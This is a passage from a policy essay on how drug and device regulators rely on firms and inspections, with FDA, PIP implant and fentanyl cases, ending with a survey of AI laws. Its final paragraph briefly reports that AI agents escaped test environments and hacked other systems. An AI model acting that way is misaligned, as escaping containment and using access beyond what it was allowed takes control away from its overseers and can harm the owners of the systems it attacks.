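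Inspections can also make firms too cautious. Both manufacturers and FDA investigators told Macher and colleagues that factories avoid changing their processes, even when a change might improve quality. A major change brings an extra inspection, with a higher risk of official action. A factory that has changed nothing can tell a new inspector that the last one was satisfied. Macher and Nickerson had earlier suggested that the industry could save $50 billion or more a year if manufacturers were less wary of such changes.

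### When the same inspector comes back

Recalls are a better measure of quality than violations because they depend less on what an inspector notices. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) measures quality by recalls and covers 4,767 FDA inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 medical device factories. The data run from 2000 to 2006, according to Today's Medical Developments.

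Inspection results predicted later recalls well when the investigator was new to the factory, but became unreliable when the same investigator returned. Compared with an investigator's first visit, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after the second and 57% higher after the third, whatever the inspection had found.

Siemsen suggested in INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) that familiarity may let the factory relax its standards. That would be nearly the opposite of the reliance effect, because the factory would be taking less care because it expected the inspector to miss or forgive its faults. The factory may instead have behaved as before while the inspector looked less closely, leaving more faults uncorrected. The study is also observational, and the FDA may have had reasons to send the same inspector back to a troubled factory.

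Ball and colleagues estimate that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total, for $800,000 in extra travel, or $8,000 per recall avoided. Evaluators who work inside an AI developer get to know that company much better than a visiting inspector does, so they may learn more but also run a greater risk of becoming too familiar with it.

### What happens between visits

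In *Decay, Shock, and Renewal*, Anand, Gray and Siemsen (2012) used repeated FDA inspections of drug factories to study how well staff kept to quality routines. They report that adherence tended to decay over time and that an inspection halted the decay. Mergers seemed to make the decay worse, while acquisitions seemed to stop it. In the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable*, Anand says a merger distracts people with arguments over who is in charge and worries about their jobs, whereas the buyer in an acquisition is usually a healthier company and may bring better quality controls.

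Anand attributes the decay to complacency, which can set in without anyone deciding to leave mistakes for the FDA to find. In the Medical Industry Leadership Institute's *Better, But for How Long?* (2014), Siemsen therefore advises the FDA to give priority to factories that have gone longest without a visit and to inspect after every merger. He also advises companies to refresh their routines regularly, for example through mock inspections that involve senior managers.

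Richard Manning of the consultancy Bates White, commenting in the same publication, was not surprised that attention wanes. He thought the study could not answer some important questions, including how to prevent the lapses. The study also relies on inspectors' findings to measure adherence, and Macher and colleagues' results show that an apparent decline between visits can easily be a difference between factories instead.

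The COVID-19 pandemic caused a much larger interruption, which was not a response to anything the factories had done. The FDA made about 79% fewer foreign drug inspections and 35% fewer domestic ones in 2022 than in 2019, according to Health Affairs' *Global Drug Inspections Post-COVID-19*. In 2023 the total was still almost 40% below its earlier average of around 4,300 a year, Fortune (2024) reported. In *FDA Global Drug Inspections*, Cuddy, Lu and Ridley (2023) found that citations rose dramatically after the interruption, even though every factory now had advance notice of a visit and could tidy up first.

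If factories had been relying on inspectors, they should have done more of their own checking during the pause. Any extra checking was evidently not enough to prevent the rise in citations, which counts against a strong reliance effect. It does not rule out a weak one, because faults that inspectors would normally have ordered factories to correct had longer to build up, and the pandemic disrupted staffing and supplies. An agency that can do fewer inspections may also start with the factories it considers riskiest, which would raise the citation rate even if no factory had become less careful.

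### Whether one check crowds out another

Managers have limited time and money, so a demanding new check could draw effort away from dangers it does not cover. Down, Schroeder and Shepardson (2022) tested this in *Operational Externalities of Intense Scrutiny over Financial Reporting Controls*, using a change in accounting law. After several large frauds, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. From 2004 it required larger public companies to have outside auditors examine the controls behind their accounts. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly traded shares were exempt. The new audits were a heavy burden, and audit fees rose by 97% when they began.

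Down and colleagues looked at FDA-regulated companies and recorded whether each received a Form 483 in a given year. Before the change, about 26% of the larger companies received one each year. That share then fell by 7 percentage points relative to the exempt companies. If the audits had taken effort away from the factories, the FDA should have found relatively more deficiencies at the larger companies, not fewer. After adjustments for differences such as age, growth and financial health, estimates of the drop range from 8 to 17 points, with the largest coming from a comparison limited to smaller firms.

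This is probably because some controls serve more than one purpose. A company that strengthens its internal audit department to improve its accounts can also use it to check whether factory staff follow procedures. Device makers gained more than other firms, which fits this explanation because the FDA requires them to carry out management reviews and quality audits that resemble financial controls.

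Companies in financial distress gained less, which Down and colleagues take as a sign that these companies put their finances first. A small AI developer that suddenly faced several audits might have to make the same choice.

The strictness of the check also seems to have mattered. In 2007 the smaller companies had to start assessing their own financial controls, but they did not need a full audit. Down and colleagues found no detectable change in these companies' FDA results when they compared them only with the companies' own earlier record. The results did improve relative to those of slightly larger companies, whose audits became less demanding at the same time.

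These results held when Down and colleagues included only companies that the FDA had inspected that year. But they counted deficiencies by company, so the results cannot show which factories improved. The results also provide little evidence about the reliance effect, because no manager expects an accountant to discover a contaminated drug, so the audits gave companies nobody new to rely on for safety. The audits could have harmed safety only by taking time and money away from it, and on average they seem to have helped it instead.

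### Injury reports that arrive late

Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, checked how often device makers met the usual 30-day deadline for reporting problems to the FDA. They compared the date on which each manufacturer said it had learned of a problem with the date on which the FDA received the report. Their data cover 3,028 manufacturers from September 2019 to December 2022. The firms filed 71% of reports on time, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, which also gives the number that were clearly late:

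| Type of event | Reports | Clearly late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 13% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14% |
| All | 4,432,548 | 600,497 | 14% |

About two-thirds of the late reports took more than six months to arrive. Another 685,094 reports had missing or invalid dates. BMJ Group includes these in its headline figure of more than 1.2 million late reports, although some may have been on time.

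Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk class III devices were late, compared with 6.9% for class I. Everhart and colleagues could not determine why firms reported late. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of all late reports, so the pattern may largely reflect how a few companies work. A firm may also need longer to investigate a problem with a complicated implant than one with a bandage. The delays therefore cannot be confidently blamed on the thorough review of class III devices or on their protection from lawsuits.

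Galasso and Luo found that public injury reports make litigation more likely, which may be why some firms delayed reporting. If so, the legal liability that can encourage a firm to design a safer product would also discourage it from telling the regulator about a dangerous one. Whatever the reason for a delay, the FDA can't act on a danger that only the manufacturer knows about.

### Trials that companies owe after approval

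Since 1992 the FDA has offered "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious diseases. A company can start selling such a drug based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, but must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or better. Xu, Zhao and Petruzzi (2020), in *Inducing Compliance with Post-Market Studies for Drugs under FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, give the example of ProAmatine, a treatment for low blood pressure that entered the market in 1996. Two decades later its manufacturer had not completed the required study, even though the FDA had offered three extra years of patent protection for doing so.

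Once a drug is on sale, its maker has little to gain from a trial of whether it works and may have a lot to lose. Trials also become harder to run, because patients can get the drug from their doctors without the risk of receiving a placebo. If the FDA wants to withdraw an unproven drug, it may face resistance from patients and doctors and a long legal process.

The threat of withdrawal can determine whether a company gains financially from running a trial. Suppose a hypothetical drug earns $100 million a year and has eight years of sales left. The trial would cost $50 million, take three years and have a 30% chance of showing that the drug doesn't work, in which case sales would stop. A company that runs the trial can expect to make $600 million, from three certain years of sales and a 70% chance of five more, minus the cost of the trial. If it never runs the trial and the FDA never acts,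 it makes $800 million. Running the trial is therefore more profitable only if the company expects that it would otherwise lose the drug within six years. If the chance of failure were only 10%, that threshold would be seven years.

Xu and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a fuller model, in which the FDA does not know how much the trial costs the company or how hard the company is trying. They propose that the FDA offer companies a choice of deadlines with different fees. In a simulation based on ProAmatine, which assumes the drug has an 85% chance of success, the manufacturer has a 34.7% chance of complying if the FDA can't enforce a withdrawal, and a 65.8% chance under their scheme if a withdrawal takes two years on average.

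In both the example and the model, the company can put off the trial because it is already selling the drug. This explains the delay without the reliance effect, since the company knows that nobody else will run the trial.

Estimates of how often companies are late with confirmatory trials depend on which trials are counted. HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted by the end of 2021 had incomplete trials. Only 35 of those 104 had a trial past its original completion date, though four had trials between five and almost twelve years late. HCPLive, a medical news site, reported that of 100 trials that companies had completed or should have completed by September 2021, 54 were late.

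Congress gave the FDA more power over confirmatory trials at the end of 2022. According to FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025), the agency can now require that a trial be under way before it approves the drug, or within a set time afterwards. It can also set enrolment targets and a completion date, and it has broader power to withdraw approval if the company does not pursue the trial diligently.

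Companies seem to have responded. Citeline's *FDORA Effect?* reports that of 11 novel products that received accelerated approval in 2023, ten already had confirmatory trials under way or finished. Starting trials early may well produce answers sooner. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports that confirmatory trials of cancer drugs finished faster if they had begun before approval, though companies may also start early when they are confident in a drug.

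In *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano counted 24 overdue confirmatory requirements in January 2026. Half were less than about five months late, seven were more than a year late, and the longest delay was 59 months. The inspector general counted drug applications rather than individual requirements, so the totals are not strictly comparable, but very long delays appear to have become rarer.

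The new law probably isn't the only cause of the improvement. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the time from accelerated approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 years between 2013 and 2023, and most of that period came before the law. The number of overdue trials could also fall because fewer drugs need a trial to confirm their benefit. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes an analysis of 385 cancer drug approvals from 2006 to 2025, which found that approvals based on how many patients' tumours responded were becoming more common. If the FDA gives such a drug regular rather than accelerated approval, its maker does not have the same duty to confirm the benefit.

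### A randomised test of inspections

California's workplace safety agency chose some employers in dangerous industries for inspection by lot, in effect providing the random assignment that the studies above lack. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 employers inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar employers that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the employers not chosen, injury rates at inspected employers fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

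This is much stronger evidence of causation than the drug and device studies provide. Because the agency chose employers at random, it did not favour those already getting worse. The injury figures came from insurance claims, so they did not depend on how closely an inspector had looked.

But inspection is more effective at preventing workplace injuries than rare product harms. Workplace injuries happen often and on the employer's premises, so managers soon see whether a precaution works, and a bad record can raise the firm's insurance costs. A defective implant may injure patients years after it leaves the factory, and the maker may never hear of it. Inspectors can also see workplace hazards such as a missing machine guard, but they can't see that an implant will fail in five years.

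The method also would not work for very rare harms. If each of the 409 inspected employers had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster in any year, the whole group would average about one disaster every two and a half years, which is too few for anyone to detect a 9% reduction. The same would be true of the catastrophes that people fear most from advanced AI.

The experiment also measures only the effect of being inspected. The employers that were not chosen knew the agency could still inspect them. If the existence of inspectors had made every employer in California less careful, it would have affected both groups alike, and the comparison would not have shown it.

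### Why repeated checks may work differently

A firm that faces a single review has a reason to satisfy the reviewer until approval. The possibility of later inspections gives it a reason to stay careful afterwards, provided that inspectors look closely and can penalize it. This would explain why inspections seem to improve care, while Rogers found no detectable change in injuries when similarity review ended for many devices in 2015. It also fits the evidence on confirmatory trials, since companies moved faster once the FDA could delay approval until a trial had started.

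The evidence that being inspected makes a firm more careful is fairly strong for common workplace injuries but only moderate for drug and device factories. The evidence that repeated inspection works better than one-off approval is weaker still, because it comes from comparing separate studies of different products. Nobody has tested the two on the same firms.

None of the researchers measured whether firms believed the regulator would catch their errors, the belief behind the reliance effect. Most studied what happens when checking is weak, such as when inspectors stay away, grow familiar with a factory or cannot enforce a deadline. Firms often seem to do less in those conditions. A firm might also do less because it trusts a thorough and dependable checker, but these studies would be unlikely to reveal that.

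## How far drug and device regulators rely on the firms they oversee

Inspectors may see a factory for only a few days every year or two, so a regulator gets much of its information from the firm itself. The FDA relies on companies' evidence when it approves a product based on trials they designed and ran. It relies on their judgement when it lets them decide which problems need a full report, and on their money because industry fees pay for much of its work. Reliance on evidence is the easiest of the three to defend because the agency can check the evidence.

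### Evidence the FDA can reanalyse

A drug company chooses which patients to study, how long to follow them and what to compare its drug with. The FDA comments on the plans but doesn't run the trial. It normally receives the data on each patient, so its statisticians can repeat the company's analyses and run others.

In 2000 a medical journal published six months of results from CLASS, a large trial of the painkiller celecoxib. Over that period, patients on celecoxib had fewer ulcers and ulcer complications than patients on older painkillers. But some patients had stayed in the trial longer, and FDA reviewers, who had the complete data, concluded that the trial had not shown an advantage in the serious complications it was meant to measure. The article could mislead readers without any invented results because it covered only six months.

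Reanalysing a company's data can't show how a device performs in patients the company never enrolled. Dhruva and colleagues describe the Impella RP, a pump that supports a failing heart. In the studies before approval, 73.3% of patients survived for 30 days or until they left hospital or started longer-term treatment. In a trial after approval, fewer than 30% did. The lower survival was among patients who would not have qualified for the earlier studies. Both figures could be accurate, but the first was a poor guide to survival once doctors used the pump on sicker patients.

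Device trials often leave out "training patients", the patients on whom surgeons learn to use the device. Suppose 4 of a surgeon's first 20 patients have complications, and 4 of the next 80. A trial that counts only the later patients reports a complication rate of 5%, while the rate for all 100 is 8%. Many device trials also have no comparison group of their own and compare their results with those of past patients. Since 1997 the law has required the FDA to consider the "least burdensome" way of evaluating a device, so Congress is partly responsible for how little evidence the agency asks for.

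Firms often don't supply the later evidence that could justify the FDA in accepting thin evidence at first. Of 792 device studies that the agency ordered after approval between 1991 and 2020, only 54 were randomised trials. Dhruva and colleagues also cite research on 28 high-risk devices approved in 2010 and 2011. Firms and other investigators planned 204 follow-up studies of these devices, and had completed 13% three to five years after approval and about a third after eight to ten years. When Dhruva and colleagues wrote, the FDA had never sent a warning letter or imposed a penalty over a late device study.

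### Fees and deadlines

The FDA requested $7.2 billion for the 2027 fiscal year, including $3.9 billion (54%) that would come from company fees, according to Al-Faruque (2026) in *This Week at FDA*. Drug companies have paid such fees since 1992. A company pays the review fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug. But Congress has to renew the fee programme every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms with industry before each renewal.

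Careers can also tie regulators to industry. Al-Faruque reports that the former director of the FDA's device centre and two other former senior officials there have started a venture capital fund. An official who hopes to work with an industry later has a reason not to antagonise it, though the fund doesn't show that these three favoured anyone while in office.

The best evidence of harm concerns the deadlines that companies got in return for their fees. Under the 1992 law, the FDA had 12 months to rule on a standard application and six months for a priority one. In 1997 Congress cut the standard period to ten months. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared the timing of approvals between 1950 and 2004 with what happened to the drugs afterwards. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* reports that after the law passed, the FDA became 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug during the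 final two months before its deadline as during the rest of the review. Approvals had not clustered this way in the previous four decades.

Drugs approved in those two months were about three times as likely as others to leave the market later, and two to seven times as likely to receive a "black box" warning, the most severe kind of safety label. Difficult cases might take longer, so the researchers checked whether these drugs had seemed riskier from the start. The drugs were no more likely than others to be the first of their kind, to have gone before an advisory committee or to treat conditions that often put people in hospital.

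FDA staff challenged the study's data in a letter to the journal that published it. Withdrawals are rare, so reclassifying a few drugs can change such a ratio considerably. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. A separate team, Downing and colleagues (2017), studied 222 new drugs and biological products approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved close to the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems. Yet drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer problems than the rest, so speed alone can't be the cause. Perhaps reviewers finish easy cases quickly and run out of time on hard ones.

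This makes the link between deadlines and later safety problems fairly convincing, but it is not evidence that companies buy approvals. Carpenter thought the FDA mainly feared that investors and patient groups would criticize it for running late. An agency funded entirely by taxpayers would face the same pressure if it had the same deadlines and too few reviewers. His remedy was more money for staff, which industry fees can provide as well as taxes can.

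### When firms summarised their own injury reports

In the late 1990s about 15 FDA employees were reviewing thousands of device injury and malfunction reports a month, many of them nearly identical. Larry Kessler, an FDA official at the time, called the work "mind-numbing". KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* describes his solution, which was to let makers of some devices send the agency certain reports in a spreadsheet every three, six or twelve months instead of filing them one by one. Reviewers could then look for new problems or sudden increases. Companies still had to report each death individually in the public database.

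The spreadsheets were not public, and the FDA eventually stopped publishing the list of devices they covered. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations. The hidden database received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports, so a surgeon who checked the public one would have seen less than 1% of the total.

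After Douglas Kwazneski saw a stapler lock up during an appendix operation, he searched the public database and found nothing about the problem. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. The FDA defended the programme as a way to handle problems that were already "well-known and well-documented with the FDA". But many surgeons didn't know about these problems, and they were the ones who could choose a different stapler or have a spare ready. Robert Califf, who had led the agency in 2016 and 2017, said he had never heard of the programme.

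Related exemptions went further. One let makers of pelvic mesh file a single public injury report for allegations made in lawsuits and attach a spreadsheet with as many as 1,175 cases. Another let companies summarise deaths recorded in medical registries, and one filing covered 347 deaths. The system also relied on firms to sort incidents correctly, and some apparently did not. According to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database*, the files the agency later released included deaths, which companies were not supposed to put there.

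The FDA formally ended the main programme in June 2019. By then it had granted 108 exemptions and received more than six million reports, MedTech Dive reported. The agency maintained that nearly all the data since 2017 were already public, but RAPS noted that, by the FDA's own figures, it accepted more than 190,000 injury reports under the old programme in the first nine months of 2018. In October 2021, the agency tightened its oversight of surgical staplers.

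The FDA had no responsibility gap by the three tests, because it had a duty to monitor staplers, access to the reports and the power to act. The programme damaged the second line of defence, the hospitals, which had the duty and the power to choose safe equipment but lacked the numbers. A shortage of staff explains why the FDA wanted spreadsheets but not why it kept them secret, since publishing a spreadsheet takes far less work than reading 10,000 reports.

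### Certifying the firm instead of the product

Software makers can release an improved version every few weeks, but the 1976 device law was written for products that change slowly. The FDA therefore proposed in 2017 to approve medical software based partly on how much it trusted the manufacturer, as Al-Faruque (2022) describes it in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*. Under this "precertification", the agency would assess a firm's culture and working methods. A firm that did well would get a shorter review of each product and would monitor its products closely after release.

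The agency tested the idea with nine companies and explained why it stopped in FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022). Most of its reasons were legal or practical:

- **Too few firms:** a federal paperwork law requires special permission before an agency can put identical questions to ten or more parties, so the FDA stopped at nine.
- **Too few products:** it limited the trial to the De Novo route for new kinds of device, and few of the nine firms' products qualified.
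- **Effects on outsiders:** any special rules the FDA wrote for a participant's device would also have applied to similar devices from companies that had never been appraised.
- **Patchy information:** participants gave extra information voluntarily, but each kept different records, which made it hard to develop a consistent method.

The FDA also explored how far it could judge a product by the firm's working methods. It visited firms, talked to their engineers and collected 250 possible measures of quality, such as complaints, defects and how often a firm had to withdraw an update. It learned more from these measures than from written procedures. In one exercise, reviewers received summaries of a firm's appraisal in place of some of the usual paperwork. They could work with either a bare statement that the firm had passed or a full report, but anything in between raised more questions than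 it answered.

The FDA concluded that an appraisal of a firm could not replace a review of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It wasn't ready to name even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. A careful firm can still build a tool that misreads scans from a kind of patient missing from its data, and only a test of that tool would reveal the problem. The FDA's pilot did not compare injuries under firm appraisals and device reviews, so it didn't show that trusting firms is dangerous. The agency still thinks appraisals could shorten reviews if Congress changes the law.

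A similar proposal failed in April 2026. Harrison.ai, which makes software for reading medical scans, had petitioned the FDA to exempt some radiology AI from 510(k) review if the manufacturer already held a clearance and met certain other conditions. The manufacturer would assess the risk of each new product and decide how to monitor it. The FDA replied that holding a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in the methods behind the cleared device, let alone those needed for future ones (quoted in Carey, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*).

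The FDA had evidence for this. Over several years, it had put on hold every application it eventually cleared for one type of radiology software, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing or results. Many of those applicants already had a similar product on the market. The petition also argued that radiologists would easily notice if the software got worse. The FDA answered that a doctor often can't tell whether a suspicious spot on a mammogram is cancer without a biopsy, so a wrong answer from the software may look just like a right one. The company was relying on doctors to catch errors that they often couldn't catch in time.

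### AI-enabled devices today

The software that the FDA does review often reaches hospitals with little testing on patients, because 510(k) clearance doesn't require a study that follows patients forward in time. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked up 950 AI-enabled devices in the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion reported for 510(k) devices in general. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement.

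Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Public companies made about half of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch early. Public companies may also sell more units and so hear about more faults, which would raise their recalls even if their products were no worse.

Later evidence makes the link with missing validation look weaker. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices and found that manufacturers had recalled 43. Devices with missing information on clinical studies had an estimated 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with published studies, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. The US health department told Healthcare Brew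 (2025) that it could not confirm the earlier study's numbers. In both studies, most AI devices had no recall. The finding that recalls come early is better supported than any explanation of which devices are recalled, and it suggests that the first year of use is revealing faults that more testing could have found.

The FDA has not finished its general policy on AI devices. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance on what makers should submit and how they should manage a device throughout its life. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising this guidance is among the agency's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October. The FDA also plans draft guidance on generative AI. MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

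In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to the agency's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is not guidance and doesn't propose any change of policy. But its questions show that the agency is considering, among other things, whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker monitors the device thoroughly afterwards, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This exchange is worth considering because software can record its own performance much more easily than an implant can. Given the record of unfinished device studies, though, there is good reason to make the monitoring a condition of staying on the market.

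Many of these devices will run on a general-purpose model from another company. The FDA holds that the device maker must evaluate the finished product. Suppose a developer changes the model behind a tool that summarises patients' notes, and the tool starts to leave out drug allergies. The device maker has a duty to prevent this but may not know that the model has changed. The developer knows about the change and could reverse it, but has no duty to test the summaries. This would be a responsibility gap between the two firms, even though neither had broken a rule.

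A contract could close this gap by requiring the developer to give notice and to let the device maker keep the old version until it has tested the new one. The FDA asks about such contracts, and about technical controls that would have the same effect. It also suggests that developers could file information about their models with the agency, and that device makers could cite it with permission. Filing would be voluntary, so the FDA would know most about the developers that chose to file.

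### The PIP breast implants

In Europe, private companies do much of the device checking that the FDA does in the United States. The manufacturer of a high-risk device chooses and pays a certifier, called a notified body, that a national government has authorised. The French firm Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. For about a decade, PIP filled many of its breast implants with a cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had described in its application. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants, which ruptured more often than other brands.

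Each party held part of the task:

| Party | What it checked | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| PIP | Its own materials and production | Stop using the industrial gel |
| TÜV Rheinland | The design documents and PIP's quality system | Visit without warning, suspend the certificate |
| The French regulator | Reports of problems after sale | Inspect the factory, ban the implants |

According to the European Court of Justice in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the certifier, TÜV, made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and never examined the firm's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's staff hid the industrial gel before the inspectors came.

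An inspector could have exposed the fraud cheaply, without laboratory tests, by comparing the firm's invoices with its sales figures. Suppose a factory sells 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel. It needs 30 tonnes of gel a year. If its invoices show that it bought only 10 tonnes of the approved gel, most of the implants must contain something else.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, argued that TÜV should have made such checks. The court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to visit unannounced, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Germany's highest civil court then dismissed her claim. In other cases, however, France's highest civil court overturned a ruling in 2018 that had cleared TÜV, and a Paris appeal court found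 it negligent in 2021.

The French regulator inspected the factory in March 2010, after surgeons reported ruptures and an informant came forward, and took the implants off the market. A French administrative court later ruled that the agency had acted too slowly on warnings it received in 2009.

Until the warnings arrived, there was a gap among the outside checkers, because none of them met all three tests of duty, information and power to stop the danger. PIP itself met all three, so the tests taken literally show no gap, but outside checks exist partly because a firm may lie. TÜV had the power to look for the wrong gel but, as the European court read the law, no general duty to do so. The regulator had the power to ban the implants but no early sign that anything was wrong, and it could reasonably assume that a certified firm was making what it had described.

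Fraud explains why the gel was in the implants, and the gap helps to explain why it stayed there so long. A lack of resources explains little, because checking the invoices would have been cheap. Neither reason for taking less care fits PIP, whose managers knew what they were selling and hid it from the certifier. The firm went bankrupt and could not pay damages, which is why so many patients sued the certifier. European law now requires unannounced visits to manufacturers of such devices at least once every five years, with tests of samples.

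### The fentanyl programme

Some fentanyl products dissolve in the mouth or are sprayed under the tongue, and act within minutes. The FDA approved them for sudden bursts of pain in cancer patients who already take strong opioids every day. The same dose can stop a patient's breathing if their body isn't used to opioids. So from 2012, doctors had to pass a test and enrol in a programme before prescribing the products to outpatients, and pharmacies had to enrol too. The manufacturers ran the programme jointly and sent the FDA regular reports on how well it was working.

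Rollman and colleagues (2019) obtained those reports under the freedom of information law for a study in the medical journal *JAMA*. Analyses of insurance claims suggested that between 35% and 55% of the patients were not used to opioids. Claims data can miss medicines that patients paid for in cash, so the true figure may have been lower. The programme existed to prevent such prescribing, yet for years neither the manufacturers nor the FDA made substantial changes. In December 2020 the agency announced that doctors would have to document a patient's tolerance with each prescription.

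Unlike TÜV, both the manufacturers and the FDA had the information. The manufacturers had agreed to run the programme and could remove a doctor from it. The FDA had to review their reports and could demand stricter rules or, ultimately, withdraw the drugs. Both pass all three tests, so there was no responsibility gap at this level, yet neither acted. Perhaps each thought the other would respond first, as mutual reliance would predict, but the documents don't show what they expected of each other.

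There was something close to a gap in oversight when the danger was a particular doctor who prescribed recklessly. The FDA doesn't license doctors, and they may legally prescribe a drug for unapproved uses. State medical boards can discipline doctors and had the clearest duty to act, but they didn't receive the programme's data. The manufacturers were best placed to know who was prescribing, because drug companies track sales closely. But the reckless doctors were also their best customers, which gave the companies a reason not to use that information.

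Fraud contributed here too. In 2019 a jury convicted John Kapoor, the founder of Insys Therapeutics, and four other former managers of a racketeering conspiracy that involved bribing doctors to prescribe the company's fentanyl spray. Bribery can explain many improper prescriptions, but not why the FDA left the programme largely unchanged when the reports showed improper use. A staff shortage doesn't easily explain it either, because the manufacturers had already done the analysis and the agency only had to act on it. A more likely explanation is that nobody had decided in advance how much improper prescribing would count as failure. The FDA would have had much less room to wait under a rule that, for example, triggered stricter controls if 10% of patients lacked opioid tolerance.

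### The case for relying on firms

Regulators would also do harm if they trusted only their own tests. A company that has worked on a drug for ten years knows more about it than a reviewer can learn in ten months, and repeating the company's trials would keep effective treatments from patients.

Suppose a drug will save 1,000 lives a year if the company's trial is right. If the trial is wrong, the drug will kill 1,000 people a year for five years before anyone notices. The regulator could repeat the trial, which would take two years and always give the correct answer. Repeating it would lose 2,000 lives if the drug works and save 5,000 if the drug is harmful. The second trial would therefore save lives on average only if the chance that the first was wrong is above 2,000 in 7,000, or about 29%. Few regulators would have that much doubt about a well-run trial whose data they had reanalysed.

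Philipson and colleagues (2008) made a similar comparison for the user-fee law in the *Journal of Public Economics*. They estimated that getting drugs to patients sooner had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Drugs that the FDA approved under the law and that were later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of about 56,000 years of life, as an extreme upper limit. The estimate depends on how much good the average new drug does, and it counts only harms serious enough to end in a withdrawal. Even so, deadlines could cause some bad approvals, as Carpenter and others found, and still leave patients better off overall.

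This is a strong argument against duplicating trials, but it doesn't justify everything regulators have left to firms. Reanalysing a company's data takes place during the review and need not delay it. Publishing the stapler reports would not have kept any device off the market. Inspectors could have made a surprise visit to PIP and spent an hour comparing its gel invoices with its sales without delaying anyone's treatment.

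## How far those who oversee AI rely on its developers

Drug companies produce most of the evidence the FDA uses to assess their products, but the agency can reanalyse their data and refuse approval. No American regulator can do both with a frontier AI model. The outside checks in place in December 2026 differ in who defines the danger, who produces the evidence about it and who can stop a model that looks too risky.

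### What the laws require

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise safety concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines for a first violation go up to $1 million, which is less than an average day's revenue for any developer the act covers.

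Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). None of the three laws requires a developer to get official permission before releasing a model. Three proposals in Congress would let the federal government block a dangerous model, but none had become law by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

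The European Commission has stronger powers. The Next Web reported that since August 2 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps within the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think a research exemption covers such tests.

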